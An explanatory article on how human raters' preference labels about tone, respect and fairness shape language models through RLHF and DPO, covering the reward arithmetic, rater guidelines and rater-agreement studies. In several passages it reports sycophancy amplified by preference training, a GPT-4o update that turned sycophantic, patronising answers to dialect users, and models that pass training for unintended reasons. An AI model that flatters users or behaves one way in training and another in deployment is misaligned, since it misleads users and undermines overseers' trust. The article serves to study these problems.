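# How Human Raters' Judgements of Tone, Respect and Fairness Shape Language Models

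## How a judgement about tone becomes a training signal

Preference-based fine-tuning is a stage of language model training that uses judgements about which of two replies is better to change how a model writes. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. After its initial training on huge quantities of web text, it can continue a passage but is poor at conversation. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model that had received only this initial training, continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, followed by unrelated web text about gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a version of the same model with further training, gave the name and the dates of the presidency and stopped.

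Some of that further training is imitation, in which developers train the model to produce answers similar to good examples. Preference-based fine-tuning comes afterwards. A person, known as a rater (or annotator, or labeller), reads two replies to the same message and picks the better one. Training on many thousands of these picks gives the model a lasting tendency to write the kind of reply that raters prefer. Lambert describes this stage as largely about style and preferences that are hard to quantify. Developers also train models on tasks that a program can mark, such as mathematics problems, but no such program can mark a reply for condescension. For manners, they depend on a person's judgement or another model's imitation of it.

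### Content, manner, respect and fairness

Suppose a user asks why a spreadsheet shows a row of hash signs instead of a date. A courteous reply might read: "Your date is safe. The column is just too narrow to show it. Drag the column's right edge outwards, or double-click that edge, and the date will appear." A condescending one might read: "Don't worry, spreadsheets are a lot to take in if you're not technical! Your date is safe. The column is just too narrow to show it. Drag the column's right edge outwards, or double-click that edge (you can do this!), and the date will appear."

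The two replies give the same diagnosis and remedy, so their content, meaning what a reply asserts or recommends, is practically identical. They differ in manner, meaning the tone, formality, directness and warmth with which a reply addresses its reader.

Tone is the attitude that the wording conveys, such as warm, blunt, preachy or hedged. The condescending reply does rather well on tone alone, since it is friendly and encouraging and contains no rude words. But it lacks respect, which means treating the user, and any people under discussion, as having equal standing and as able to judge for themselves. The user asked about a column, and the reply assumed they were out of their depth, though they never said so. A blunt answer can still show respect, since it may take for granted that the reader is competent.

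Fairness means treating like cases alike, and checking for it usually takes more than one reply. The cases may be groups that a reply discusses. A model is unfair towards a group if it looks at the same employment figures and describes one country's migrants as hard-working and another's as a burden. The cases may also be users. A model is unfair between users if it gives the courteous answer to the spreadsheet question when it is written in standard English and the "not technical" answer when it is written in dialect. Neither user could discover this from their own conversation. The cases may also be viewpoints, as when a model writes a confident brief when asked for the best case for rent control, but a string of caveats when asked for the best case against it. A model can be fair in one of these ways and unfair in another. For example, it might describe every group considerately and still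 talk down to users who belong to one of them.

### From a rater's choice to a model's habit

First, a model generates two or more candidate replies to a prompt, the message it must answer. Developers generally want these candidates to come from the model they are training or a close relative because, as Lambert explains, models differ in their patterns of writing, and labels are more useful when the replies come from a related model. Raters can therefore choose only among tones the model already produces. If it never gives a plain, respectful answer to the spreadsheet question, raters cannot choose one.

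The rater reads the candidate replies and records a preference label. Some interfaces offer a five-point scale with a tie in the middle; Anthropic's early work used eight points, which rules out a tie. Developers commonly reduce this grade to a record of which reply the rater chose and which the rater rejected, so a slight preference counts the same as a strong one. Lambert points out that the chosen reply is only better than the alternative on the screen, and that both may be correct or both wrong. When a rater picks the less patronising of two patronising replies, the label does not show that both were patronising.

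The judge in an open preference dataset can be a person or an AI model. According to *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), UltraFeedback and the Tülu 3 mixture rely on AI judges of the GPT-4 class, while HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 rely on human raters.

Developers next train a reward model on the labels. This is usually another copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the reward, for any prompt and reply. A higher reward predicts that raters would favour the reply. The last step is the policy update, where "policy" means the language model considered as a rule for choosing replies. The language model writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring replies more probable. The whole sequence is called reinforcement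 learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose method later models followed, used 33,000 prompts for its reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. In that final stage, the reward model scored new replies in place of the raters, who had never read them. The training therefore depended heavily on exactly what the reward model had learned from the raters' earlier choices.

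### The arithmetic of a 65% majority

Most reward models rest on a statistical model of choice that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each reply a score r and sets the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B as

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A gap of zero between the scores gives 50%, and a large positive gap gives close to 100%. Adding 5 to both scores changes none of the predictions, because only the gap matters. A reward of 2.3 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the reward of another reply to the same prompt, and does not by itself show that a reply is courteous or good.

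To fit the scores, training minimises a loss for each label:

loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

The loss is small when the reward model scores the chosen reply well above the rejected one, and large when it scores the rejected reply higher.

Suppose 100 raters compare the two spreadsheet replies and 65 choose the courteous one. Each of those 65 labels pushes the gap up, and each of the other 35 pushes it down. The strength of each push equals the probability that the reward model currently gives to the opposite verdict. When the gap is zero, every push has strength 0.5, so the gap grows. It stops growing once the reward model predicts 65% for the courteous reply, because 65 upward pushes of strength 0.35 then balance 35 downward pushes of strength 0.65. The gap at that point is ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62.

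What happens to the policy depends on a further number. A model that chases reward without restraint drifts into text that scores well and reads badly, so developers subtract a penalty for departing from the starting model, and a coefficient, β, sets the size of that penalty. (The measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to express how far one probability distribution lies from another.) Lambert derives the policy that would maximise reward minus penalty exactly. It takes each reply's probability under the starting model, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and rescales so that the total comes to one. When only two replies are at issue the rescaling cancels out:

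new odds of A over B = old odds × exp((r_A − r_B)/β).

For the spreadsheet replies, the multiplier is exp(0.62/β). The table gives the courteous reply's share of the two replies for two starting models, one that produced both equally often and one that produced the courteous reply only a tenth of the time.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Share after training, from 50% | Share after training, from 10% |
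|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.86 | 65% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 3.4 | 78% | 28% |
| 0.2 | 22 | 96% | 71% |
| 0.1 | 488 | 99.8% | 98% |

At β = 1, a model that began with even odds reproduces the division among the raters. At β = 0.1, it gives the courteous reply about 998 times in 1,000, and the preference of the other 35 raters almost disappears. (Any theory of how to combine raters has to address whether those 35 were careless or really wanted something else.) Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1. They also prove the general result that the ideal policy raises the majority's share to the power 1/β, so an 80% majority becomes 99.9999% at β = 0.1.

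For manners, the more telling case may be a near-tie, where training can turn a slight preference into a verbal tic. Slocum and colleagues consider two synonyms between which a reader has no strong preference. Suppose 52% of raters lean towards one of them. If the model starts out using both words equally often, the ideal policy uses the preferred word 69% of the time at β = 0.1 and 99.97% of the time at β = 0.01.

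The starting model matters too, as the right-hand column shows. A reply that starts with zero probability stays at zero, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the loss of the minority option in such lopsided cases "preference collapse", and reports it in two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B.

All of this is an idealisation. A real reward model fits many thousands of pairs with shared parameters, and often has only one label for each pair, so it must estimate a figure like 65% from similar pairs. Real training stops short of the optimum, and the policy chooses among countless replies. The Bradley-Terry formula can match any split on a single pair, but if raters prefer warm to plain, plain to blunt and blunt to warm, no three scores will reproduce their choices. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar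 (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the fit is then the closest approximation that scores can express, with the most frequent pairs in the data weighted most heavily. The table is a guide to the direction and rough size of the effect, not a forecast of what any particular model will do.

Many developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, applies the same loss to the language model itself. In place of a reward, it uses β times the logarithm of the ratio of the reply's current probability to its probability under the starting model. Training widens the gap in this quantity between the chosen reply and the rejected one. Under the same assumptions, the ideal solution is also the same, so the table holds for DPO too. Lambert notes that in practice DPO often lowers the probability of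 both replies, but lowers that of the rejected one further. Some researchers suspect that the lost probability goes to replies outside the training data, which here would mean replies in a manner that raters never compared with any other.

The arithmetic so far covers two replies, but a manner is a feature of thousands. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) extends the arithmetic to many replies for sycophancy, which is agreement or praise that the user's claim or work does not warrant, and the same reasoning applies to any manner. The method divides the possible replies to a prompt into those that show the manner and those that do not, then averages exp(r/β) within each group, weighting each reply by how likely the starting model is to produce it. (The paper's β is the inverse of the β used here.) The manner becomes more common if its group has the higher average.

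Because the exponential magnifies high scores, a group's best examples count for more than its typical ones. Suppose half of a model's effusive replies score +1 and half score −1, while its plain replies all score 0.2. The plain replies score higher on average, and under a heavy penalty (β = 5) they become more common. At β = 1, effusive replies become more common, because their exponentiated scores average 1.54, compared with 1.22 for plain replies. Training can therefore amplify a manner that raters don't like in general, if they like its best examples enough.

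### What one label leaves open

The 65 raters who chose the courteous spreadsheet reply may have disliked the presumption in the other one, or they may have preferred a shorter reply (28 words against 45). A few may have wrongly felt that the plainer reply was more accurate. The label is the same whatever the reason. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* lists what the single reward number has to reflect: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length, taste, the rater's culture and the design of the interface.

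Suppose the reward is a weighted sum, with one weight for respect and another for each word of length. The two replies differ by one step of respect and 17 words, so those differences must account for the fitted gap of 0.62. A reward model can attribute the whole gap to respect, the whole gap to length (at about −0.036 a word), or any mixture of the two, and fit the labels equally well. Another thousand labels on the same pair would not help decide between these options. The choice affects predictions only in other conversations, such as one with two equally respectful answers of 60 and 120 words. A reward model with all the weight on respect scores these answers equally, while one with all the weight on length predicts that 90% of raters will prefer the shorter.

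Pairs that included long respectful replies and short condescending ones would separate the effect of tone from that of length. More generally, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) state in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that the data must contain every combination of the features that influence raters, because nobody can separate the effects of two features that always occur together. In one of their examples, work-related questions naturally draw formal replies, so informal answers to them hardly ever appear, and the labels cannot show whether raters like formality or just the professional answers that come with it.

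They also measured how a partial overlap between two qualities affects a reward model's accuracy. Using UltraFeedback replies scored for truthfulness and for following instructions, they defined an artificial reward that gave truthfulness a quarter of the weight and following instructions three quarters, and used it to pick the winning reply in each pair. They then trained reward models on sets of pairs in which the two qualities were more or less strongly correlated. On new examples with the same correlation as the training data, accuracy fell only from 69.3% at zero correlation to 67.6% at a correlation of 0.9. On examples where the correlation was reversed, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%, where guessing would score 50%. The correlation in the original UltraFeedback data is 0.63.

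Neither quality in that experiment is a matter of manner, but the argument applies to any two qualities that tend to occur together. The first pair of numbers is worrying because a developer who tested the reward model only on data like the training data would have noticed almost nothing wrong. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) had already described how a learned reward can do almost perfectly on held-out examples by relying on features that merely accompany the real cause, and then fail once a policy optimises against it.

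Ordinary replies often mix manner with content. To illustrate tone, Lambert prints two answers to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt one recommends practising the slides a few times, sleeping, and not overthinking. The warm one sympathises, then suggests practising once, choosing one or two points for the audience to remember, and resting. The warm reply also gives different and arguably better advice, so a rater who picked it may have been choosing it for the plan. Lambert's *Beyond “Just Style”* compares answers from two versions of Tülu 3, with and without preference training, and finds that the version with it gives similar information in longer answers with more structure and formatting. Lambert considers style and information intertwined. That seems right for real text, and it makes the labels hard to interpret.

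A rater's judgement also depends on what they happen to notice. When a reply has both strengths and weaknesses, according to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), raters construct a judgement from whichever dimension stands out. The same person could reward tone in one comparison and completeness in the next without changing their mind. The paper recommends asking separately whether a reply is accurate, complete and clearly written. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025) asked raters separately about content and style, and found that they agreed more about content. Separate questions therefore make it clearer what a rater is judging, but judgements of manner remain just as personal.

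Another remedy is to build pairs that differ in only one feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used such pairs to test models trained to predict preferences, and the models went against the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations across the biases studied. Without that kind of control, high agreement with the labels proves little. *Style over Substance* (2026), an audit of preferences between descriptions of emotion, found that predictors without access to the descriptions' content matched AI judges with seven billion parameters.

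Comparing replies reveals nothing about how raters judge a manner that the replies share. Suppose both spreadsheet replies had opened with "Great question!" The phrase would add the same amount to both scores, and the subtraction in the Bradley-Terry formula would cancel it. Even if all 100 raters detested the phrase, their labels would not show it. Pukdee and colleagues derive an exact result for data in which the winning and losing replies to a prompt are drawn independently of each other. A reply's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among the winners to its frequency among the losers, so a reply equally common in both groups scores zero. In real data, a whole manner can come close to this balance. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found politeness markers almost equally frequent in chosen and rejected replies.

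If the policy later drops "Great question!" or starts to say it twice, the reward model will still score the reply, but it will base the score on similar phrases in other pairs. To find out what raters think of "Great question!", developers have to show them a reply without it.

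## Documents: what raters are told about tone, respect and fairness

Raters work from instructions. Developers have published some of these, and journalists have obtained others. The instructions are evidence of what a company wanted, but they can't show whether raters followed them or what a model learned from the labels.

### What the early instructions asked for

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes OpenAI's guidance for judging InstructGPT. Raters had to check that replies were helpful, truthful and harmless, with manner covered under helpfulness and harmlessness. A helpful reply used clear language, did not ramble, and did not assume context that the user hadn't supplied. A harmless reply treated people with "kindness, respect and consideration" and avoided biased language about groups. In borderline cases, raters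 were to ask which reply they would prefer to get from a customer assistant. This test introduces a standard of customer-service politeness without describing it.

OpenAI used this version for the final evaluation, where truth and harmlessness usually outranked helpfulness. When raters labelled the training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness first, so they should have preferred a useful but brusque reply to a gracious but less useful one.

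Anthropic mostly chose not to define "helpful" and "harmless" when it collected the dataset now known as HH-RLHF. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) write in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that they "simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". They hoped that varied data from many people would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked set.

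Anthropic gave raters more detailed instructions for the helpfulness task on a linked page. It told them that the AI should always be polite and friendly, but that its warmth should suit the situation. A user with a painful personal problem might need empathy, for example, while one with a practical question probably wants a concise answer. In one example, a user asks how to introduce a new dog to their cat. Anthropic criticised a reply that called the pets cute and asked to hear more about them, because it was friendly but gave no help. It praised a reply that recommended a slow, controlled introduction and suggested seeing a professional if serious problems arose.

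*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) divides good conversation into 23 short rules for DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, which a rater could understand one at a time. Several rules about respect for people and groups ban insults, threats, stereotypes, attacks on someone's identity, and microaggressions (subtle expressions of bias against historically marginalised groups), though no rule requires politeness. Others limit warmth by forbidding Sparrow to claim feelings or build a relationship with the user.

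The condescending spreadsheet reply, which reassured a user who had never claimed to be "not technical", shows how much these differences could matter. A rater following Anthropic's guidance would count its friendliness in its favour and its padding against it. An OpenAI rater could object to the padding, the unsupported assumption or the lack of respect, but only after noticing them. DeepMind had a rule that fits the case almost exactly, "Do not make assumptions about the user", but oddly listed it under misinformation, next to the rules on financial advice and conspiracy theories. That rule seems a better defence against condescension than the one on insults, which the spreadsheet reply doesn't break.

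### One verdict or many

The format of the task determines how much of a rater's opinion is recorded. OpenAI's raters ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt, and the reward model was trained on those rankings. For evaluation, raters also scored overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions, including whether a reply was inappropriate for a customer assistant, denigrated a protected class or expressed a moral judgement. The answers to the last question didn't show whether the user had asked for a moral judgement. Of these three questions, only the one about customer assistants received enough yes answers to show a clear difference between models.

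OpenAI ran a separate exercise on toxicity, which it defined as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" text. Raters scored each output from 0 to 2, then scored it again relative to what they would expect after that input. The second score allowed for context, since a coarse continuation of a coarse sentence may be no worse than expected. Raters then ranked the outputs. Unlike in the labelling for training, they had to put manner first, favouring the less toxic of two plausible continuations even if it was slightly less plausible.

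Anthropic collected one choice per pair of replies, dropped the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight. For harmlessness, raters tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful of its two replies, which then became part of the conversation. Toxic language and help with a bank robbery both counted as harm, so a label could not show whether the rater objected to a reply's manner or its content. The conversations also tended to get worse as they went on. Bai and colleagues concede that this is probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour. A model can learn from such pairs that one insulting answer is worse than another without ever seeing a gracious answer to a hostile user.

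DeepMind collected preferences and judgements about rules separately when training Sparrow. In one task, raters chose the best of several replies. In another, they saw a single rule, tried to make Sparrow break it, and then rated on a five-point scale whether it had. DeepMind trained one set of reward models on the preferences and another model to predict rule violations, then used both in reinforcement learning. If raters liked a funny reply that insulted someone, it could get a high preference score and still be marked down for the insult.

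Glaese and colleagues tested whether the specific rules helped. They collected 1,078 conversations in which people tried to make the model break either one specific rule or a general rule against harmful statements. Two raters then independently checked each conversation against each rule, and nobody judged more than five rules for the same conversation. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance), was 0.53 on whether any specific harm rule had been broken and 0.37 on the general rule. Specific rules evidently made the task clearer, though agreement does not prove that the raters were right. Agreement on microaggressions was low even with a specific rule.

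The general rule uncovered harms that the specific rules had missed in at least 19 of 566 conversations. All of these harms involved misinformation or hazardous information. The specific rules may already have covered disrespect fairly well, or people asked to find "harm" may not think of being patronised.

Even the people who wrote the rules could disagree about a reply. In one conversation, a user wanted help finding a boyfriend and said they would like someone kind and caring, like Sparrow. Sparrow said in part of its reply that it was clearly not a male. One author thought the reply assumed the user was a woman. A second pointed out that it did not, and a third observed that it failed to make clear that Sparrow had no gender. Glaese and colleagues suspect that subtle cases need this kind of discussion, which a rating form does not allow for.

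Rules about single replies are especially poor at capturing fairness. Glaese and colleagues point out that Sparrow could obey the rule on stereotypes in every conversation and still hardly ever mention women when users asked about notable scientists. A rater who read only one of those conversations would find no violation to report.

### Choosing people to fill the gaps

All three developers left a good deal to the rater's judgement, so how they chose raters was in effect part of the instructions. To test sensitivity to offence, OpenAI asked candidates to flag "sensitive" passages, meaning any likely to provoke strong negative feelings, including judgemental or political text, and compared their choices with its researchers'. Candidates also ranked replies, wrote answers to delicate prompts, and said which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable judging. The company aimed for about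 75% agreement with its researchers on flagging and ranking. Candidates with a different but defensible idea of what was offensive would have found it harder to get the job.

Anthropic selected raters by their writing rather than by agreement. It read samples of its most prolific workers' writing and kept those whose conversations were varied and sophisticated, on the theory that good writers would be good judges. DeepMind recruited native English speakers in the UK with at least an undergraduate degree. They practised on five to ten tasks with model answers and explanations, and DeepMind used ratings only from those who passed at least 75% of its comprehension checks. DeepMind's practice tasks were probably the more direct way to teach a standard of manner, because raters could see an expert's verdict on a particular reply.

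### The preachy reply

OpenAI's yes-or-no question about moral judgement was an early sign of the complaint that models sound preachy, which later guidelines addressed directly. In July 2025, Business Insider described training documents for a Google project called Mint. Google defined a "preachy" reply for its raters, listed phrases to avoid and reserved the lowest score for judgemental replies.

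In one example, the question is whether it is worse to be homeless or to get the wrong sandwich order. The rejected reply calls the comparison inappropriate. Its tone is stiff, but it contains no insult or sarcasm, so a rater looking only for rudeness might accept it.

The objection does worse on respect. The question is so lopsided that whoever asked it is almost certainly joking or testing the chatbot, and the objection treats them as if they needed to be told that homelessness is serious. The objection has some merit, because homeless people are also owed respect and the question uses them as a prop. But the answer "being homeless, by a very long way" takes their situation just as seriously without scolding anyone.

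That answer also shows that the rejected reply fails quite badly on content, because it never answers the question. The reply fails on respect too, but only slightly on tone. A separate score for preachiness can distinguish these faults, provided raters don't also use it to punish unhelpfulness.

A list of phrases makes raters' judgements more consistent, since anyone can spot a phrase, but whether a phrase sounds preachy depends on the context. "It is important to remember" sounds preachy before a moral but is sensible before the maximum dose of a medicine. A model could also learn to avoid every phrase on the list and still lecture in other words.

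OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) uses a similar example to illustrate being non-judgemental. A user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved reply mentions the industry's heavy regulation and starts on the plan. The rejected reply opens with ethical questions for the user to consider first. Both are courteous, but the rejected reply assumes that an adult who wants to start a legal business hasn't thought about the ethics of selling tobacco.

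### From instructions for people to standards for models

That example comes from a company specification, a public document about how models should behave. Such documents, together with AI judges, have partly replaced rater instructions.

Anthropic took an early step in *Constitutional AI* (2022). People still supplied the labels for helpfulness, but an AI model compared replies for harmlessness using written principles. A developer could now change the standard of harmlessness by editing those principles instead of retraining raters.

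*Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes a prompt for an AI judge that addresses the model as "an expert rater". The prompt instructs the judge to consider the reply carefully, use its overall judgement and ask itself a series of questions, in wording that closely follows Anthropic's 2022 guidance for crowdworkers. The questions cover whether a reply is offensive or discriminatory, assists a dangerous or illegal act, or gives sensitive advice "without modesty or care". The judge then gives a single yes or no, so the same answer covers both rudeness and help with a crime, as in Anthropic's harmlessness task. Anthropic's regular workers could discuss difficult cases with the researchers on Slack, whereas an AI judge has only the prompt and whatever it learned about offence in earlier training.

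OpenAI's Model Spec covers much more than harm, and its guidance on manner has changed several times. The first version, from 2024, included the defaults "Encourage fairness and kindness, and discourage hate" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. In a later version, OpenAI described the default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". It also tried to keep warmth from becoming flattery. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode*, the model was to act as a "firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise".

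In March 2026, OpenAI explained how it ranked these aims. Tone and style were the easiest defaults to change, and a model could adjust them in response to hints in a conversation. Only an explicit instruction could override the defaults of truthfulness and objectivity. A user who asked for a roast could get one, despite the default against abuse. When warmth conflicted with honesty, the model was supposed to be polite but not tell white lies that could amount to sycophancy.

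The rule about hints complicates fairness, because a model that adapts its tone to the way people write will sometimes treat two users with the same question differently by design. This is considerate when one user is in a hurry and the other is upset. It is much harder to defend when the model responds to a user's dialect with a simpler, more patronising answer. A default that allows the first kind of adjustment needs some way to exclude the second.

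The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that the company had reorganised the document around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI has retired much of the detailed guidance on style. Manner now falls largely under care, which includes "following relevant social and professional norms". Human agency, meaning people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, is close to respect.

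How much this changes in practice is unclear. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in both philosophy and practice. But a reference to social norms leaves manner more open to interpretation than a description of a style does, because someone or something has to decide which norms are relevant. Anthropic's new constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026 and used in training, likewise relies more on explaining the reasons for good behaviour than on listing separate principles. The models now do more of the interpreting than they did in 2022, when Anthropic left crowdworkers to decide what "helpful" meant.

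### What people still do

OpenAI says that tone and style can be "difficult to convey in prose", and hopes that the example replies in its specification will demonstrate them. This difficulty may be one reason companies still pay people to read and write replies.

*Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025) reported that contract workers hired through the platforms Alignerr and Outlier were reviewing people's conversations with Meta's chatbots to improve the chatbots. The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots* reported that contractors for Google compared Bard's answers with ChatGPT's, then rewrote Bard's answers to match or beat ChatGPT's. Rewriting, unlike choosing between replies, can introduce a tone that none of the replies had. The Meta contractors in the article's title were testing the safety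 of other companies' chatbots, and Meta says it does not train its own AI on the results.

When a chatbot speaks, people can also judge its tone of voice, because a sentence that reads as courteous can sound bored or sarcastic aloud. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reported that exposed project files from Scale AI, a company that supplies data work, included labelled audio clips for training Meta's chatbot speech, along with documents on standards of expressiveness.

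The reports on Meta show that people were still reviewing conversations and testing chatbots well after AI judges became common. Neither those reports nor the large developers' public documents establish what share of the judgements about manner still comes from people.

A well-written standard does not guarantee the behaviour it describes. *SpecEval* (2025) notes that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025 made the model sycophantic, although the Model Spec prohibited sycophancy. OpenAI says its models fall short of the specification because training may lag behind a revision, may accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and can never cover every situation. It adds that a model may give the right replies in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a situation that training did not include.

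## Studies of raters: who judges, how much they agree and how stable their judgements are

Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset contains 169,352 comparisons by only 115 people. One rater judged each prompt, as Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) note in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. If that rater found a reply patronising, the data can't show whether anyone else would have agreed, or whether the same person would have thought so a week later. Later projects recruited far more people and recorded who they were. Some also collected many judgements of the same reply.

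### Recruiting raters across countries

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a website that connects researchers with paid participants. They matched their British and American samples to census figures for age, gender and ethnicity, and ran 33 national studies so that the countries with the most Prolific workers would not dominate the rest of the sample. Participants had to speak English, and the sample still leaned white, Western and educated.

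Participants said how important various qualities were to them in a language model, then held about six conversations: two on any subject, two on something they valued and two on something controversial. Up to four models answered each opening message in 50 words or fewer, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the rating as a score from 1 to 100, which participants didn't see. The model with the highest score then continued the conversation. Unlike the companies in the previous section, Kirk and colleagues deliberately gave no guidelines on what made a reply good.

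Nearly everyone wanted models to be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance scores between 86 and 89. They differed much more on whether a model should reflect their own values (average 54, standard deviation 26). These stated priorities correlated only weakly with the reasons people later gave for choosing a particular model. Developers could therefore arrive at different standards of manners depending on whether they used survey answers or inferred the standards from people's choices.

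No model pleased most people. In the American sample, even the most popular one had at most a 45% chance of winning the opening round. Rankings also varied by region: Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among African participants than overall, and PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans. These differences may not reflect cultural taste, because people in different places asked about different things, and the order of the leading models also changed across random samples of 100 people. But individuals' preferences still differed when they asked almost the same question, such as whether God exists.

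Kirk and colleagues simulated how the choice of raters affects other people by letting 100 participants pick one model for the whole American sample. A panel of 100 white participants chose a model that was slightly better for the average person than a representative panel's choice, but worse for non-white participants.

Almost every PRISM participant wrote their own prompts, so most replies had only one judge. Zhang and colleagues addressed this in Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. At least ten people judged the replies to each of 2,582 prompts. Raters chose the best of four replies and explained 44% of their choices. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The researchers hired raters through a data-labelling platform at $28 to $90 an hour, trained them and tested their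 attention.

The same team also commissioned a nationally representative survey of 15,000 people in those five countries. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts and chose between replies that expressed contrasting values, such as traditional and secular ones. Opinion varied widely within every country. The 21 language models the team tested were much more alike, and their English answers matched only 41% of people's preferences.

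These values affect both content and manner. In one illustration, a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss". One reply wishes them the support of their faith, and another reminds them that healing takes time. Both are kind, but a religious reader might find the second cold, and a secular reader might find the first presumptuous. When Zhang and colleagues generated four replies independently, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average, so raters would rarely have had the chance to choose one. When they asked a model to write four replies with diverse values in one go, the figure rose to 60%. (What the PRISM and Community Alignment labels reward is a matter for the later section on preference data.)

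DICES, which Aroyo and colleagues introduced in *DICES Dataset* (2023), has fewer raters but many more judgements of each reply. According to *SimBench* (2025), a collection of tests that includes DICES, the larger DICES set has 990 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot. Its 173 raters came from the United States and India, and about 72 of them answered each question. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) lists the topics of the questions as harm, bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of safety policy.

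Seventy-two answers give a rough idea of how opinion divides. If 65% of them favour one verdict, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way. With ten raters it is about 30 points, so even Community Alignment's repeated prompts give only a very imprecise estimate of how opinion divides on any one reply.

However, the DICES raters judged safety, which covers only part of respect. In one conversation, the user says they are fine, and the chatbot replies, "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though." Raters had to say whether this was unsafe for any reason. A rater who found the reply sulky, or thought it pressured the user, could only answer that it was unsafe, that it was safe or that they were "unsure".

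### What an agreement rate means

Suppose two raters each read 100 replies and mark the ones that sound condescending. Each marks ten, but only four of the replies they mark are the same. They agree on those four and on the 84 that neither marked, so their agreement rate is 88%. But two raters who each marked ten replies at random would agree on 82 of the 100 on average, because both would mark 1% (0.1 × 0.1) and both would leave 81% unmarked (0.9 × 0.9).

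Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much of the possible improvement on chance the raters achieved:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33.

Kappa uses the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha, the measure DeepMind used for Sparrow's rules, but handles only two raters. Serious faults of manner may be rare, so raters could often agree by chance on a question like "Is this reply condescending?", and a high raw agreement rate means little by itself. The correction for chance agreement is smaller when raters choose between two replies. If each rater picks the left-hand reply half the time, chance agreement is 50%, and an observed rate of 88% gives a kappa of 0.76.

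Early RLHF projects reported raw rates of agreement on which of two texts was better. Ouyang and colleagues found that the raters who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who had supplied no training data agreed 77.3% of the time. In OpenAI's earlier work on summarisation, researchers agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues reported about 63% agreement between researchers and crowdworkers. If chance agreement was 50%, 72.6% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45, and 63% to about 0.26.

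An average agreement rate of 73% between raters could describe very different patterns. Raters might split 84 to 16 on every pair of replies, or they might agree unanimously on 46% of pairs and split evenly on the rest. In the second case, about half of the labels reflect a real consensus, and the others depend on who happened to be judging.

Raters can have a majority view even when agreement between them is low. In the spreadsheet example, 65 of 100 raters chose the courteous reply over the condescending one. Two raters picked at random from the 100 would agree only 54.5% of the time, for a kappa of 0.09. But 100 coin tosses would produce 65 or more heads only about twice in a thousand attempts, so the preference for courtesy is real, though 35 raters didn't share it.

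### Why raters disagree

The best remedy for disagreement depends on its cause. For *Diverging Preferences* (2024), researchers examined 100 randomly chosen disagreements from each of two preference datasets and listed the causes, which fall under four headings: unclear tasks, differing tastes in style, differing views on refusal, and error. To test whether the list was usable, three of the researchers independently classified 50 new cases from each dataset.

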